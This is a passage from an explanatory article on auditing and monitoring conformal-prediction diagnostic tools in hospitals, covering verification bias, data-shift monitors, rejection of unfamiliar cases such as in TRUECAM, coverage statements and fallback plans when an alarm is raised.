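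Another sequential test, the conformal test martingale, looks for any departure from exchangeability. It ranks each new patient's nonconformity score among the earlier ones and bets that the ranks will be uneven. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) explains that the test raises an alert once the stake passes a preset level. Unlike the test above, which responds only to misses, it can respond to changes that leave coverage intact. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* mentions another method that targets only harmful changes, but notes that these sequential methods have not yet been used to judge whether there is enough evidence about a deployed system.

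### What spoils an audit

All these calculations depend on the hospital learning the right diagnosis for a representative sample of patients. Late diagnoses can make the sample unrepresentative. If they take three months, an audit in June measures how the tool performed in March. The first diagnoses to arrive may also come from the easiest cases. The hospital should therefore wait for a fixed period and then count everyone it saw on the dates being audited, including patients whose diagnosis is still uncertain.

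Leaving out patients with incomplete follow-up can also bias the result. Li and colleagues excluded people who were alive when last seen but whose follow-up ended before two years. They kept people who died within that time, so the sample probably contained too many deaths.

Doctors also confirm some diagnoses more often than others, which causes verification bias. Suppose 50 patients have a pulmonary embolism and the tool lists it for 40 of them, so true coverage of embolisms is 80%. Doctors scan 90% of those 40 patients but only 20% of the other 10. The scans confirm 36 embolisms that the tool listed and two that it omitted, so coverage in an audit of confirmed cases is 36/38, or about 95%.

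A hospital that knows the scanning rates can correct for them. Dividing 36 by 0.9 and 2 by 0.2 gives 40 and 10, and therefore the true figure of 80%. But this estimate is very uncertain, because two patients represent ten. It is better to choose patients at random, whatever the tool listed, and establish their diagnoses carefully. Where a scan would be hard to justify, the hospital could follow the patient up for three months instead.

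The tool can also influence the recorded diagnosis. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it. This was reasonably safe in a silent trial, because the surgeons could not see the predictions. In normal use, a surgeon might operate because the model predicted an obstruction, and the prediction would then be counted as correct. Experts who review cases for an audit should therefore not see the prediction set. The tool would still have influenced which tests doctors ordered. To prevent this, the hospital could hide the predictions from doctors for a random share of patients, which would be easiest to defend while the tool's benefit is unproven.

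### Warnings that need no diagnosis

Because diagnoses arrive late, hospitals would like a warning from data they have immediately. One approach is to use software to compare recent inputs or model outputs with older ones. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated this on past records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death within two weeks, and they monitored its output for changes over 14-day windows.

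The monitor found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, although a test of the pandemic period as a whole found none. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for blood clots. Subasri and colleagues did not measure coverage, but these changes mattered because the model became worse at ranking the risk of patients with respiratory diseases. A switch to a more sensitive heart test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift.

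A monitor can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested monitors on two networks that read chest X-rays. These networks convert each image into a long series of internal numbers and use them to calculate their answers. The researchers altered the internal numbers without changing any answer. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

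They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise. The internal monitor raised an alarm for 97% of these changes and the output monitor for 52%. The change in the networks' average probability best indicated how much their probabilities had worsened, while a measure based on the internal numbers best indicated the loss of ranking ability. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it wants to detect before it chooses a monitor. Neither network had met the researchers' own quality standard. The study also did not test whether any monitor could predict a loss of coverage, which standard detectors failed to do on Lee's supply-chain data.

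Set size is the easiest signal to monitor because the tool already produces it. A sudden rise in empty or very large sets is a good reason to investigate. But stable set sizes don't guarantee that coverage has held, as the Boston kidney-disease test showed.

### Rejecting unfamiliar patients and slides

Software can also check each case separately and withhold a prediction if the case differs too much from those the model was trained on. The sepsis alarm that Boussina and colleagues studied does this by comparing each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). If the data resemble neither group, the alarm labels the case "indeterminate". It did so in about 20% of the time windows for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it.

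Rejection reduced false alarms, but Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest tracking the rejection rate weekly or monthly and updating the model when the rate changes.

TRUECAM, which *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in June 2026, combines rejection with prediction sets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, the preprint of that work, describe a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer on tissue slides. It has three parts:

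1. A modified network keeps unfamiliar images far from familiar ones in its internal numbers, so that software can recognise and reject them.
2. A filter discards ambiguous parts of the slide, such as normal tissue. In one model, this removed two-thirds of the training image patches.
3. Conformal prediction lists one cancer type, or both if the case is uncertain.

The researchers used 941 slides from one public collection and 1,306 from another. In tests on the first collection with a 95% target, the original network gave a wrong diagnosis for 14 patients, and TRUECAM did so for fewer than four. TRUECAM gave no single answer for about 15 patients, so the improvement came partly from leaving hard cases to a pathologist and partly from a more accurate network.

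To test whether TRUECAM could reject cancers it wasn't built to identify, the researchers added slides from 631 patients with other cancers, mostly of the bladder. When half of the patients had one of these cancers and TRUECAM rejected none of them, coverage was 47.8%. This result follows from the test's design, because TRUECAM can only name lung cancers. Its prediction sets are always wrong for the half without lung cancer, so 95% coverage of the lung patients gives about 47.5% overall.

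More usefully, TRUECAM caught 92.9% of the foreign slides at one setting, and 95% of the slides it rejected were foreign. Catching 99% meant also rejecting 39% of the lung cancer slides. To allow for the foreign slides it misses, the system uses conformal risk control, which makes it list both cancer types more often. Coverage then stayed close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures of foreign and lung cancer slides. But the researchers warn that unfamiliar slides in a hospital may differ from those they used to set the cut-off, so the same detection rate is not guaranteed there.

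Recognizing a different organ is also easier than recognizing the gradual changes that hospitals face. When the researchers moved a model from one lung cancer collection to the other, rejecting unfamiliar slides made it more accurate on the rest, but they could not identify what had caused the difference. They also did not test how pathologists would use the system. CLP Magazine reports that later tests included breast, brain and kidney cancers and a task with 46 possible answers, which addresses an earlier concern that TRUECAM had been tested only on tasks with two possible answers.

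### What a coverage statement should contain

A doctor or hospital buyer needs more information than "90% coverage" to judge whether the figure applies to their patients. The table gives an invented example for a tool that lists causes of breathlessness.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | 90% of patients, on average |
| Measured coverage | 267 of 300 later patients (89%; 95% confidence interval 85% to 92%) |
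| Calibration patients | 200 consecutive adults at this hospital, January to March 2026 |
| Worst group | Pulmonary embolism: 24 of 30 patients covered (80%; interval 61% to 92%) |
| Typical set size | 1.9 diagnoses out of 12 on average; one diagnosis for 120 patients, correct for 102 of them |
| When the claim lapses | March 31, 2027, or earlier if an audit raises an alarm or the model, threshold, laboratory equipment or patient mix changes |

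The worst group matters most to a doctor who suspects an embolism, because the tool omitted embolism for six of the 30 patients who had one. The statement should also list the groups that had too few patients to test. A hospital that looks for the worst of many small groups will sometimes find a low figure by chance, so it needs the interval as well as the percentage.

The last item sets an end to a guarantee that could otherwise sound permanent. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing a performance claim whenever someone retrains the model, changes a threshold or changes how data enter the model. It warns that new batches of laboratory chemicals, new analysers and different coding practices can change the data. A coverage statement would fit naturally in the model card, a short summary of a model and its performance. The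 FDA's draft guidance on AI devices includes an example card.

### Who acts on an alarm

An alarm protects patients only if someone has the authority to respond. The hospital could name one clinician who can suspend the tool the same day, and one technical specialist who must look for the cause. The hospital should also tell the manufacturer about the alarm, because other hospitals may have the same problem.

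The simplest fallback is to hide the prediction sets and have doctors work as they did before. A false alarm then does little harm if doctors only consult the tool, but far more if the tool has replaced some of their work. The prostate tool that Olsson and colleagues tested sent 22% of ordinary biopsies to a pathologist. If a hospital relied on it for the rest and then had to switch it off, pathologists would have about four and a half times as many biopsies to read. The hospital has to know in advance who would read the extra ones. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends testing the fallback before full deployment.

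If coverage has fallen in only one group, the hospital could suspend the tool for that group alone. It would need to tell doctors clearly that the missing output is not evidence about the patient's condition, because withheld scores may have led clinicians to miss more conditions in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

The technical specialist should find the cause before anyone changes the threshold, because a file format problem and a new disease require different repairs. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research in which mistaking a change in patients' features for a change in disease frequency led to a correction that made the model's probabilities worse. After the repair, the hospital should run another silent trial on new patients.

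The hospital should also review patients whom the tool assessed before the alarm. If the hospital confirms only one diagnosis in five, it sees 500 patients while collecting 100 confirmed cases. If coverage fell from 90% to 80% at the start of that period, the tool would make about 50 extra misses before the audit ended. The review should begin with patients whose prediction sets omitted a dangerous disease that could have explained their symptoms.

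There is little evidence on how well hospitals do any of this. Silent trials have run on current patients, and the sepsis alarm rejects unfamiliar cases in daily use. The audit by Li and colleagues and the shift monitors used stored data, while the coverage statement and the fallback rules remain proposals. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* found only a few recent reports of monitoring in routine operation. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that studies often call for clear ownership of models and rules for retiring them, but offer little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire them.
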